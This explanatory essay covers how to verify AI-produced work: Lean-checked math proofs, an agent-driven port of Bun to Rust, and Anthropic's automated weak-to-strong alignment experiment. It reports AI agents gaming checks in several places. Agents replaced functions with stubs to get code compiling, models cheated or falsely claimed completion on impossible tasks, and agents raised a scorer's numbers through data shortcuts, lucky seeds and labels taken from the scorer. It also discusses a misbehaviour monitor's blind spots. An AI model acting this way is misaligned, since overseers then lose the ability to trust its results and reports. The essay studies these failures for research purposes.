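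The sign error spread because two more results relied on the wrong one. According to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), so this is not a case of agents persuading one another. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, wasn't surprised that an error had reached several manuscripts, and thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified ones first.

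The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the release. That figure is best read as a minimum, because few people had read much of the release by then. To show that the errors cluster in the unformalised part, specialists would have to read both parts with equal care. They would also have to allow for difficulty, since the results that are easiest to formalise may also be the easiest to get right. Such a review will take a long time. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven that seemed relevant and only one with a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming.

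Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the half or more that have no Lean verification. Poor writing makes the unverified proofs harder to check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his own favourite problems. But Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he looked at were better than usual at citing other people's work.

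In an earlier experiment, reported in *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five new problems in submodular maximisation, which means choosing the best set of items when each addition is worth less the more one already has. They expected a strong student to solve any of them within a day. For each problem, they supplied one or two related papers but withheld their own conjecture. GPT-5 produced nearly correct proofs for three of the problems, and on one of those it refuted their conjecture and proved a different bound. It failed on the other two, but its false proofs looked plausible and even convincing until the researchers checked them in detail.

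On the last problem, GPT-5 proposed the same algorithm that Feldman and Karbasi had in mind. They had expected the problem to be easy, and only realised while working with GPT-5 that the algorithm might not be enough. A reviewer who expects an approach to work is less likely to notice that its proof fails. Even one of the nearly correct proofs used an inequality that holds only under a certain condition, which GPT-5 never checked. Lean would have rejected the proof without that check. Feldman and Karbasi tested only one model, now more than a year old, on five problems, so their results can't provide an error rate. They kept the study small because checking proofs by hand took so long.

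### True theorems that miss the point

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement means what its author intended. The twin prime conjecture, for example, holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. An agent might state it like this:

```
theorem twin_primes (N : ℕ) : ∃ p q : ℕ,
    p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ N < p ∧ N < q ∧ q - p ≤ 2
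```

In words, above any number N there are two primes, p and q, at most 2 apart. Nothing requires p and q to be different, which is easy to miss. An agent can use any prime above N for both, so that their difference is zero. The theorem then follows in a few lines from Euclid's proof that there is always a larger prime, and it has nothing to do with twin primes.

Suppose a reviewer notices this and adds the condition that p and q must differ. The theorem is still far too easy, because Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 5 − 11 = 0. The agent can now take any two primes above N and call the larger one p. This time the problem is a definition, because the minus sign doesn't mean what most readers assume. A thousand copies of one model could all miss this, and Lean would accept the proof every time, much as a program can pass flawed tests.

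Lean also doesn't check whether a formal proof matches the prose proof it supposedly confirms. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrated this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, using the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a false proof that factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to translate the proof into Lean, it replaced the wrong factors with the right ones, and Lean accepted the resulting proof. Anyone told only that "the proof compiles in Lean" would have thought the prose proof was correct.

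Bastounis and colleagues trace such mismatches to the way AI systems produce formal proofs. The system keeps revising its Lean version until the checker accepts it, and any valid proof of the statement counts as success, even if it differs from the original. This is fine for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but mathematicians also reuse a paper's intermediate steps, and a wrong step may have no counterpart in the Lean version.

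They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which is itself unsolvable. This result concerns the worst case over all possible texts. It rules out a perfect automatic translator, but careful people and machines may still be able to translate most papers well.

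### The Navier–Stokes proof and its statement

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize, asks whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced that the answer is no. Its proof describes a vortex that starts from rest under a smooth outside force and reaches unlimited speed in a finite time.

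Unlike most of the 722 manuscripts, this proof came from a large group of agents. About 10,000 worked on it at once, and the Navier–Stokes effort involved 2.7 million messages. OpenAI also used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from different groups of agents and pass them on. The agents reached their proof after about 88 hours, and Astra then took 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. Many of the agents' messages were almost certainly false, and errors could have spread as they did on the ExploitGym message board. But a mistaken belief could not have made an invalid Lean proof pass. This is only one success, on a problem OpenAI chose to concentrate on, but it shows that agents can share ideas heavily without corrupting the result when the final check is good.

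Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* pointed out that a person still has to confirm that the Lean statement is equivalent to what mathematicians set out to prove. The Lean proof also differs from the written paper. Bastounis and colleagues found a lemma in which the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. In another place, both the bound and the method of proving it differ. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper, not that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI concedes that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

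Astra had written the Lean version, and Bastounis and colleagues asked it to look for mismatches too. It described each of these two mismatches in a little over three minutes. So a model can find faults in its own translation, at least with some help. The researchers had told Astra which equation to examine and that they suspected a problem. They also checked the proofs by hand.

For later results, people have put more of their effort into checking that the formal statement matches the original problem. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. This is half of another Millennium Prize Problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem, and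 said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. So a handful of people can do the remaining human part of the check in about two weeks, even for a proof that none of them could have refereed in the usual way.

But that step can lag behind. On the day Alpöge released his Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also claimed a stronger Navier–Stokes result, one that needs no outside force. By 25 November, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, nobody outside the two teams had reported confirming that either formal statement matched the real problem. The Navier–Stokes proof also depended on a numerical certificate that the team had not yet released. Alpöge admits that he doesn't fully understand the Riemann proof, although James Maynard of Oxford is 98 or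 99 per cent confident in it.

A proof checker cannot determine whether a result is new or important. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results on problems that it said had gone at least a decade without progress on the main result. Scientific American reported that experts who read the paper concluded that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it.

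### What alignment research would have to define first

Some alignment research already consists of theorems, which agents could formalize in Lean. One example is Choi and colleagues' proof that debate leaves an agent's expected correctness unchanged. Checking it in Lean could rule out a mistake in the derivation, but experiments would be needed to test whether real language models update their beliefs as the theorem assumes.

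Security is another candidate. To rule out another message board like the one on ExploitGym, an engineer could try to prove that nothing one agent does can affect what another observes. The proof would need a definition of everything an agent can observe, including indirect signals such as how long a shared machine takes to respond. If the definition left out one of these signals, the theorem could be true and the agents could still communicate.

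The claims that developers most want to establish are much harder to define. One example is "this model never deceives its users". If deceiving means making false statements, a model that never answers satisfies the theorem trivially, just as letting p equal q makes the twin prime theorem trivial. If it means trying to make someone believe what the model believes to be false, researchers have to define belief and intention in terms of the model's weights, and they have no agreed way to do so. They would also have to specify which situations the theorem covers, and then find a proof about a network with billions of weights.

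Formal methods can therefore probably cover only a small part of alignment research for now, mostly theorems about algorithms and guarantees about the software around a model, although the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has made a case for using them. Agents could also propose the missing definitions, but a proof checker doesn't test whether a definition is a good one. People would have to judge that, and copies of one model might all favour the same bad definition.

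## Code with tests: the port of Bun and the limits of test suites

Few programs have been proven correct, so programmers rely on tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Tests are easy enough to run after every change, and in May 2026 they allowed one engineer to supervise AI agents rewriting more than half a million lines of code.

### Porting Bun in 11 days

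Bun is a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Memory-management mistakes had caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks. Another language, Rust, prevents many of these mistakes because its compiler (the program that turns source code into a form a machine can run) rejects code that contains them. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to translate Bun's 535,496 lines. Agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 took 11 days and used about $165,000 of computing at list prices. Most of these details come from Sumner, who works for Anthropic, Bun's owner since December 2025.

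He ran about 50 workflows, each a loop for one stage of the job, with up to 64 agents working at a time. In a typical loop, one agent wrote some code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers were copies of the same model as the author, but they saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. One of them caught code that compiled and looked plausible but handed a piece of memory to a library for later use and then freed it straight away. So copies of a model can catch one another's mistakes, at least when they don't start from the same reasoning.

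None of the first translation worked, and the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. When Sumner asked the agents to get everything to compile, they started replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty stubs and writing long comments to justify the workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem was gone within a few hours. A shared error can be easy to fix once somebody notices it, because one change to the instructions corrects every agent.

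Bun's tests were written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they also worked on the new version. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million comparisons. After the first full run, 972 test files were failing, and two days later 23 were. Sumner accepted the new version on 14 May, when every test had passed on all six platforms. By his account, the agents had not skipped or deleted any tests, and he checked by hand that the tests were running.

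The change added just over a million lines, far too many for one person to read in that time. Sumner compared a lot of the Rust code with the Zig original himself, but he mostly watched the agents' output and checked that the reviewers were catching discrepancies. He relied on the tests for everything else.

### Which defects appeared later

By 8 July Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version but broke in the new one, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, an assertion in the Zig code, a statement that something must be true, also did some necessary work. Rust leaves assertions of this kind out of the version that users receive, so that work was skipped and part of Bun's development server broke. It still worked in the version that programmers use for debugging.

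Another regression came from a placeholder. An agent had given an internal limit a small temporary value, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real one, but this never happened. Bun could therefore handle only 270,272 file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects needed more. Sumner says that two agents reviewed every line, so they either missed the placeholder or left it in. The tests evidently didn't include a project large enough to exceed the limit.

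These cases give only limited support to the claim that errors survive where checks are weak. The agents had to fix every error the tests could detect before Sumner accepted the code, so any that remained had to be ones the tests couldn't detect, and we can't tell from them where the agents made most of their mistakes. The tests had also missed many bugs in the old version, since the new one fixes 128 that are still present in the last Zig release.

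The count of 19 may well have grown since. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that the new code is in wide use. But Willison also pointed out that the new Bun was still available only as a preview on 19 July. Many of the projects that depend on Bun had therefore probably not tried it yet.

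### A test suite is a sample

A Lean proof about all whole numbers covers every one of them, whereas a test suite covers only the cases that somebody wrote down. This function is supposed to return the largest number in a list:

```
def largest(numbers):
    return numbers[-1]

assert largest([7]) == 7
assert largest([4, 9]) == 9
assert largest([1, 2, 3]) == 3
```

It actually returns the last number, but it passes all three tests because the largest number happens to come last each time.

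A large number of tests can still miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one input in 10,000 and a tester tries 1,000 inputs at random, the chance of missing it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. Good testers do better by choosing the cases most likely to fail, but they can't choose a case they haven't thought of.

Tests can also reject correct programs. One of Bun's tests expected an error when Bun read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version needed less memory per level and read the file without an error, so it failed the test.

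OpenAI found many such tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the existing code, and its fix must pass tests that it hasn't seen. Three experts had vetted each problem in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked the ones they flagged. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138. Some tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned. For another problem, the tests covered all three bugs that the original fix had dealt with, but the description mentioned only one.

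That makes 82 flawed problems, or 16 per cent of the full set. The 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems that OpenAI audited. The way OpenAI selected those problems also limited the kind of flaw it could find. If a test is so lenient that models pass it with wrong answers, the problem looks solved and never enters the sample, so the audit would miss the tests most relevant here, those that would let a shared error through.

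OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 of them. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 to be broken, or 27 per cent of the benchmark. Engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34 per cent. From these results, OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken.

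This audit did look for lenient tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, and the two reviews differed most on these. Leniency was the problem the engineers most often chose for 9.4 per cent of all tasks, while the agents' review found it in 4.1 per cent. If the engineers were right, the agents missed more than half of the lenient tests.

The scores should have raised suspicion. The best model had passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks, or about 587, but the engineers considered all but 482 broken. It must therefore have passed at least 105 broken tasks by their count. It may have submitted incomplete fixes that the tests accepted, guessed requirements that weren't in the instructions, or remembered the published solution. OpenAI's earlier audit had found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all recall details of some SWE-bench Verified problems or their solutions. Artificial Analysis,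 which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### What models do with impossible tasks

An agent that can't pass a test honestly should report this, but often it doesn't. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on Anthropic's impossible coding tasks 45 per cent of the time when the instructions didn't warn against it. With a warning, the rate fell to 12.5 per cent, according to the technology site All Things How. Opus 4.6 had the same 45 per cent rate without a warning, but its rate fell only to 37.5 per cent with one. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, gives Claude Mythos Preview's rates as 37.5 per cent without a warning and 20 per cent with one.

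These rates are all multiples of 2.5 per cent, so there may have been as few as 40 attempts in each condition. If so, the difference between 45 and 37.5 per cent is only three attempts and could easily be chance, but the drop from 45 to 12.5 per cent probably isn't. A warning doesn't always help. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer, it cut Mythos Preview's cheating rate from 13.3 to 3.8 per cent, but Opus 4.6 cheated in 24 per cent of cases without the warning and 31.6 per cent with it.

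The 29 per cent figure for GPT-5.5 measures false claims of having finished, not attempts to cheat, so it can't be used to rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the rate had risen from 7 per cent for GPT-5.4. Anthropic's default rate stayed level from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, so there is little sign in either series that the problem is going away by itself. OpenAI acknowledges a different fault in the newer GPT-5.6, which goes beyond what the user intended in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 does. Agents doing research have also cheated on scores and oversold unfinished work.

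Most real tasks are possible, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.5 continued partial records of the company's own coding sessions, with a simulator replacing outside tools. An AI monitor rated the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4, for instance by acting as though existing work was its own or by ignoring limits on what it could change. Nearly all of this misbehaviour was minor, and only 0.01 per cent of cases reached level 3.

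These figures depend on the monitor, which OpenAI also tested. On 21 real transcripts that staff had rated as level 3, it gave that rating or higher 97.6 per cent of the time. To test how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95 per cent of the level 3 cases as at least level 2, but fewer than half as level 3. OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read transcripts at levels 3 and 4, so at the time they would probably have missed most of the serious cases of a new kind. OpenAI was working on further stages of monitoring to bring such cases to reviewers' attention.

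### What a flat revert rate shows

Although companies that write code with AI can't count the errors they haven't found, they can track how often they undo a change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief asked its engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code). By April 2026 the average active developer produced 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI. The study attributes a gain of roughly 1.5 times to the AI tools, though this estimate is somewhat uncertain because developers chose when to adopt them.

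The company accepted 85 per cent of pull requests by the end, down from 91. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI reviewers covered rose from 19 to 84 per cent.

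The revert rate can stay the same while the number of hidden faults grows, because developers revert a change only after they notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide to undo it rather than patch it. Suppose that a company accepts 1,000 changes, of which 40 are faulty, and developers notice and revert half of the faulty ones. The revert rate is 2 per cent, and 20 faults remain in the code. A year later the company accepts 2,000 changes, of which 160 are faulty, but developers now read less and revert only a quarter of the faulty ones. The revert rate is still 2 per cent, but 120 faults remain, six times as many.

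The flat revert rate is evidence that AI-written changes didn't often break the product outright. If they had, customers would have complained and reverts would have risen, even if reviewers read very little. He and his colleagues also found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. They conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but accept that they could have missed slower damage. Reverts also wouldn't catch a wrong figure in a report that nobody checks.

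Other evidence on human review is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a review rate of 71.4 per cent for AI-written changes in October 2025 and 66.5 per cent a month later. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' changes that projects accepted without review fell from over 50 per cent to about 12 per cent by February 2026, slightly below the rate for human changes. That figure weights small and large projects equally. Projects that skipped reviews accepted 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests without review, compared with 25 per cent of agents' bug fixes. A bad test weakens the check on all the code it covers, but maintainers may see tests as low-risk because they don't affect users directly.

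Sumner's agents could compare their work with an existing program, and they had a large set of tests that predated the port. Alignment researchers can't count on either advantage, because the code for a new experiment has no earlier version and nobody knows in advance what result it should give. Someone will notice if the code crashes, but if it mixes up two groups of transcripts, it may produce a believable number that other agents then use in their own experiments. Researchers can catch some of these errors by running the code on made-up data with a known answer, as long as they think to include the case that goes wrong.

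## Alignment research with one score: Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

For some alignment problems, researchers know the right answers and can hide them from the agents. One of these is how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker model that makes many mistakes. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude worked on this problem for five days and scored far higher than two human researchers had. The agents also cheated in ways that no one on the team had predicted.

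### Learning from a weaker teacher

Researchers can't easily test how well people could train a model whose work they can't follow, because they would need correct answers to questions that people get wrong. Instead, they use a small model to stand in for the human and a larger one to stand in for an AI system more capable than its supervisors. In this setup the researchers have the correct answers, but they use them only to score the results at the end.

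Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this set-up in 2023. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts their finding that a GPT-4-level model supervised only by a GPT-2-level model could recover a substantial part of the performance gap between the two. This is surprising because the training pushes the stronger model to reproduce the weaker model's labels, including the wrong ones.

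An informal explanation is that the strong model has already learned a good deal about the task, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. If the teacher's mistakes are scattered, they form no simple pattern for the student to learn. But if the teacher always picks the longer of two answers, the student can learn that rule and repeat the mistake. Theorists have proposed more specific reasons why a student may not learn all of its teacher's errors, such as stopping the training early.

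Performance gap recovered, or PGR, measures how far the student gets:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy that the same strong model reaches after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent. A student that gets 75 per cent right has a PGR of 15/20, or 0.75. A student at 60 per cent scores 0, and one that does worse than its teacher scores below 0. Each extra point of accuracy in this example adds 0.05 to the PGR.

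### Nine agents and a remote scorer

Wen and colleagues used two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family, a teacher with half a billion weights and a student with four billion. They chose these models partly because each training run took less than two hours. In the main task, the student saw two chatbot replies to the same message and had to pick the better one. In two other tasks, it had to judge whether a solution to a maths or programming problem was correct.

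Each task had two held-out tests. One used the same kind of data as the training set (in-distribution), and the other used a somewhat different kind (out-of-distribution). For maths, the second test used problems from AIME, an American school competition. For programming, it used harder problems from the same collection.

The nine agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own isolated workspace, and they shared a forum for findings and a store for code. The team removed the correct labels from the workspaces. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a remote scorer, which returned a PGR. Agents could make unlimited submissions.

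Before the agents started, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers on the chat task and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the human researchers, so it doesn't show that Claude is better hour for hour. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would have put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. Still, the result shows that for the price of a used car, a developer can make a great deal of progress on a problem like this.

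### One of the methods, step by step

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. One of them, EM Posterior, reached a PGR of 0.78. It takes its name from expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical technique that alternates between guessing hidden values and refitting a model to the guesses. It works as follows:

1. Before any training, the strong model compares the two replies in each pair several times, with different wordings of the question and with the replies in both orders. Its average answer serves as its opinion, and the spread shows how stable that opinion is.

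2. The method estimates how reliable the teacher is on each pair. It takes into account the teacher's confidence, the strong model's opinion, the stability of that opinion, and whether the two agree. It has no correct labels, so it looks for the error rates that best explain the labels the teacher gave.

3. It combines the two opinions into a probability that the first reply is better.

4. The strong model trains on these probabilities in place of the teacher's labels.

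5. The newly trained model's predictions then replace its original opinions. The method recalculates the probabilities and trains the model again, for two rounds in all.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. Suppose that the strong model gives reply A a 70 per cent chance of being better, that the teacher prefers B, and that the teacher is right about 60 per cent of the time on pairs like this one. Then

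A: 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28

B: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

and the probability that A is better is 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.18), or about 61 per cent. The student learns that A is probably better, although its teacher said the opposite. If the teacher were right 80 per cent of the time on such pairs, the probability would fall to 37 per cent and the teacher would win.

The method can correct the teacher's mistakes only where the strong model is right. Suppose B is the better reply but both models favour A. If the teacher is again right 60 per cent of the time, the products are 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for A and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for B, so the method gives the wrong answer a probability of 78 per cent, up from the strong model's original 70. This is the five-agent problem again, since the calculation counts a shared mistake as two pieces of evidence. The method can learn to give the teacher's labels less weight on some kinds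 of pair, but it has no correct labels with which to detect that both models are wrong.

The other four methods also look for signs of which weak labels to trust. One, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit how the strong model groups similar replies. Another, at 0.68, starts with the examples on which the teacher is most confident and adds the rest later. The highest scorer of the five, at 0.93, searches the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that separates better replies from worse ones. It then adjusts the model so that its answers are confident and stay the same when the two replies swap places. The researchers found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive, though they call a few alien. They report that understanding and verifying these methods took far less time than coming up with them would have. That supports Leike's claim that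 evaluation is easier than generation, at least for ideas that come with a score.

### How the agents' ideas converged

The team gave each of the nine agents a different starting point. In *Import AI 454*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the researchers as describing these directions as "very ambiguous and short", with the example of combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation (drawing out what a model knows without any labels). Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that one agent was to start by using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another by changing how much weight each training example received.

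A second team of nine agents received no directions, and they soon crowded into a few approaches, above all self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. To measure this, Claude sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families of method, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the result at each step. If a share p of the agents is working on a given family, then

entropy = −Σ p · log₂ p

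with the sum running over all the families in use. Nine agents working on nine different families have an entropy of about 3.2 bits. If six of them are on self-training and three are on one other family, it drops to 0.9, and if all nine do the same thing, it is zero. In the team without directions, entropy collapsed quickly. That team made slower progress and ended with a lower PGR, though still almost three times the human score.

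Only one team worked under each condition, so chance may explain part of the difference. The researchers give a margin of error for the entropy, but they calculated it by resampling individual agents, and agents that read the same forum aren't independent.

The experiment also can't show whether the agents converged because they were copies of one model or because they read one another's findings, since both teams had the forum. There is some evidence for each cause. When the researchers asked Claude to write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool was also heavily skewed towards self-training, which points to the model. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it. On the other hand, *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) reports that eight separate research runs, with the same model and starting point but no forum, levelled off at quite different scores.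 Each run tended to stay in its own small region of similar solutions, or "idea basin". This suggests that reading one another's findings may also have contributed to the convergence.

Using several different models might help a little. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) measured how widely AI-generated research ideas were spread compared with human papers in the same areas. The human papers scored 0.599 and the AI ideas 0.554, or 7.5 per cent less. Ideas from different language models scored 0.570, so mixing models closed only about a third of the gap. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, suggests that the narrowness may be a structural property of current models that adding agents won't fix.

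Agents can converge on one method without converging on a false conclusion. The researchers could see from the score that the undirected team was doing worse, and they fixed the problem with nine short prompts. Without a score, the agents' agreement could easily have looked like a sign that self-training was the right approach.

The score also made it safer for the agents to share their work, because an agent that read about a promising method could try it and see what it scored. In preliminary trials of three ways to share findings, copying every finding into each agent's workspace, where the agent could browse them freely, worked best. This fits the debate experiments of Choi and colleagues, in which discussion helped a great deal once the agents had access to correct answers.

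The agents did worse when the researchers made them follow a fixed sequence from idea to plan to code to analysis than when they had no set workflow. Without one, they would run a quick, low-compute experiment to test an assumption before committing to a full training run.

### How the agents gamed the scorer

Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tasks hard to cheat on. In the programming task, for instance, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every difficulty level so that a model couldn't guess whether a solution was correct from how hard the problem was. The agents still found several different ways to raise the score without solving the problem.

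The agents exploited regularities in the data. On the maths task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it no longer needed the teacher. On the programming task, the solutions came from several language models. An agent worked out how to group them by the model that wrote them, and which groups contained more correct solutions.

They also took advantage of luck. Training a model involves random choices controlled by a number called the seed, so the same method gives slightly different results with different seeds. In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Suppose a method has an average PGR of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.05 from seed to seed. The best of 100 seeds will score about 0.63, even though the method hasn't improved. Part of the gain may be real,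 if that seed produced a better model, but the rest would disappear on fresh test questions.

Some agents bypassed the problem by getting correct labels for some of the test examples from the scorer, or by running the programs they were supposed to judge and seeing whether they worked.

When the researchers patched one weakness, the agents found another. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and cheated in the same ways. The researchers concede that with unlimited submissions, the held-out test was really a validation set, meaning data that researchers consult repeatedly while tuning a method.

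This affects how far the 0.97 can be trusted. Anthropic says that the team detected the hacks and disqualified the entries, and the team used the chat task for the main search because it was harder to cheat on. But the winning method came from a long search against a single test, which tends to favour methods that happen to suit that test. The true figure is probably somewhat lower. The code and data are public, but nobody outside the team seems to have repeated the experiment to measure the difference.

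Out-of-distribution tests are the usual defence against shortcuts, because a trick that works on one set of data often fails on another, but they didn't catch the shortcuts on the maths and programming tasks. Methods that relied on patterns in the data passed these tests too, presumably because the new data had the same patterns. If the most common answer is usually right for one collection of maths problems, it may well be right for competition problems. The test exposes a shortcut only if the new data lack the pattern, and a researcher who hasn't noticed the pattern can't deliberately choose data without it.

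Whether a shortcut counts as cheating depends on what the research is for. Choosing the most common answer is a sensible way to get maths problems right, and might satisfy a developer who only wanted correct answers. It counts as a hack here because the purpose was to learn how a weak teacher can supervise a strong student, and the method doesn't use the teacher. PGR doesn't reflect this difference because it measures only how often the predictions are right.

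### New datasets and a larger model

The researchers tested whether two methods from the chat task also worked on the maths and programming tasks. They could adjust the settings but not the methods themselves.

| Method | Chat-trained idea on maths (PGR) | On programming (PGR) |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The best method did well on maths and still scored about twice as high as the human baseline on programming, so it can't have depended entirely on quirks of the chat data. The second method made the student worse than its teacher on programming. That method relied heavily on the strong model's predictions from before training, which were much less accurate on programming than on maths.

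The team then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, using Anthropic's own training system and a dataset about how helpful chat replies are. The best version they found improved the result on a held-out test by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method depends on the model clearly preferring one of two replies before training, and on this data the model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels.

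The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results vanished in production. That is fair, but the trial was small. Anthropic's summary says that the team tested the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify the tested method as EM Posterior, which had scored 0.78 on the small models, not 0.97. They tested only this idea, using one simple way of asking the model for its preference. They suspect that they failed to elicit Sonnet 4's knowledge, and that letting it reason before choosing might have worked better. So the trial doesn't show that the agents' best ideas are useless at scale, but there is no evidence yet that any of them work there.

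Wen and colleagues warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with. Methods that used reinforcement learning or relied on examples in the prompt mostly failed on the small models because those models weren't capable enough, but these methods might succeed on larger ones. An agent that judges ideas by their scores on a small model may therefore discard some of the ideas a developer most needs.

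### What the score caught and what people had to judge

PGR was very effective for rejecting ideas that didn't work. Many of the ideas Claude wrote in advance sounded well founded but failed in practice. A simple method could beat a more elegant one that a panel of experts might have picked on paper. Agreement on the forum couldn't improve a method's score, because forum posts weren't part of the scoring.

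It was much worse at telling real success from the other ways to get a high number:

| Reason for the result | PGR | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The idea doesn't work | Low | The score itself |
| A pattern in the data | High | Reading the method, or new data without the pattern |
| A lucky seed | Too high | New test questions and new seeds |
| Labels taken from the scorer | Too high | Reading the agent's code and logs |
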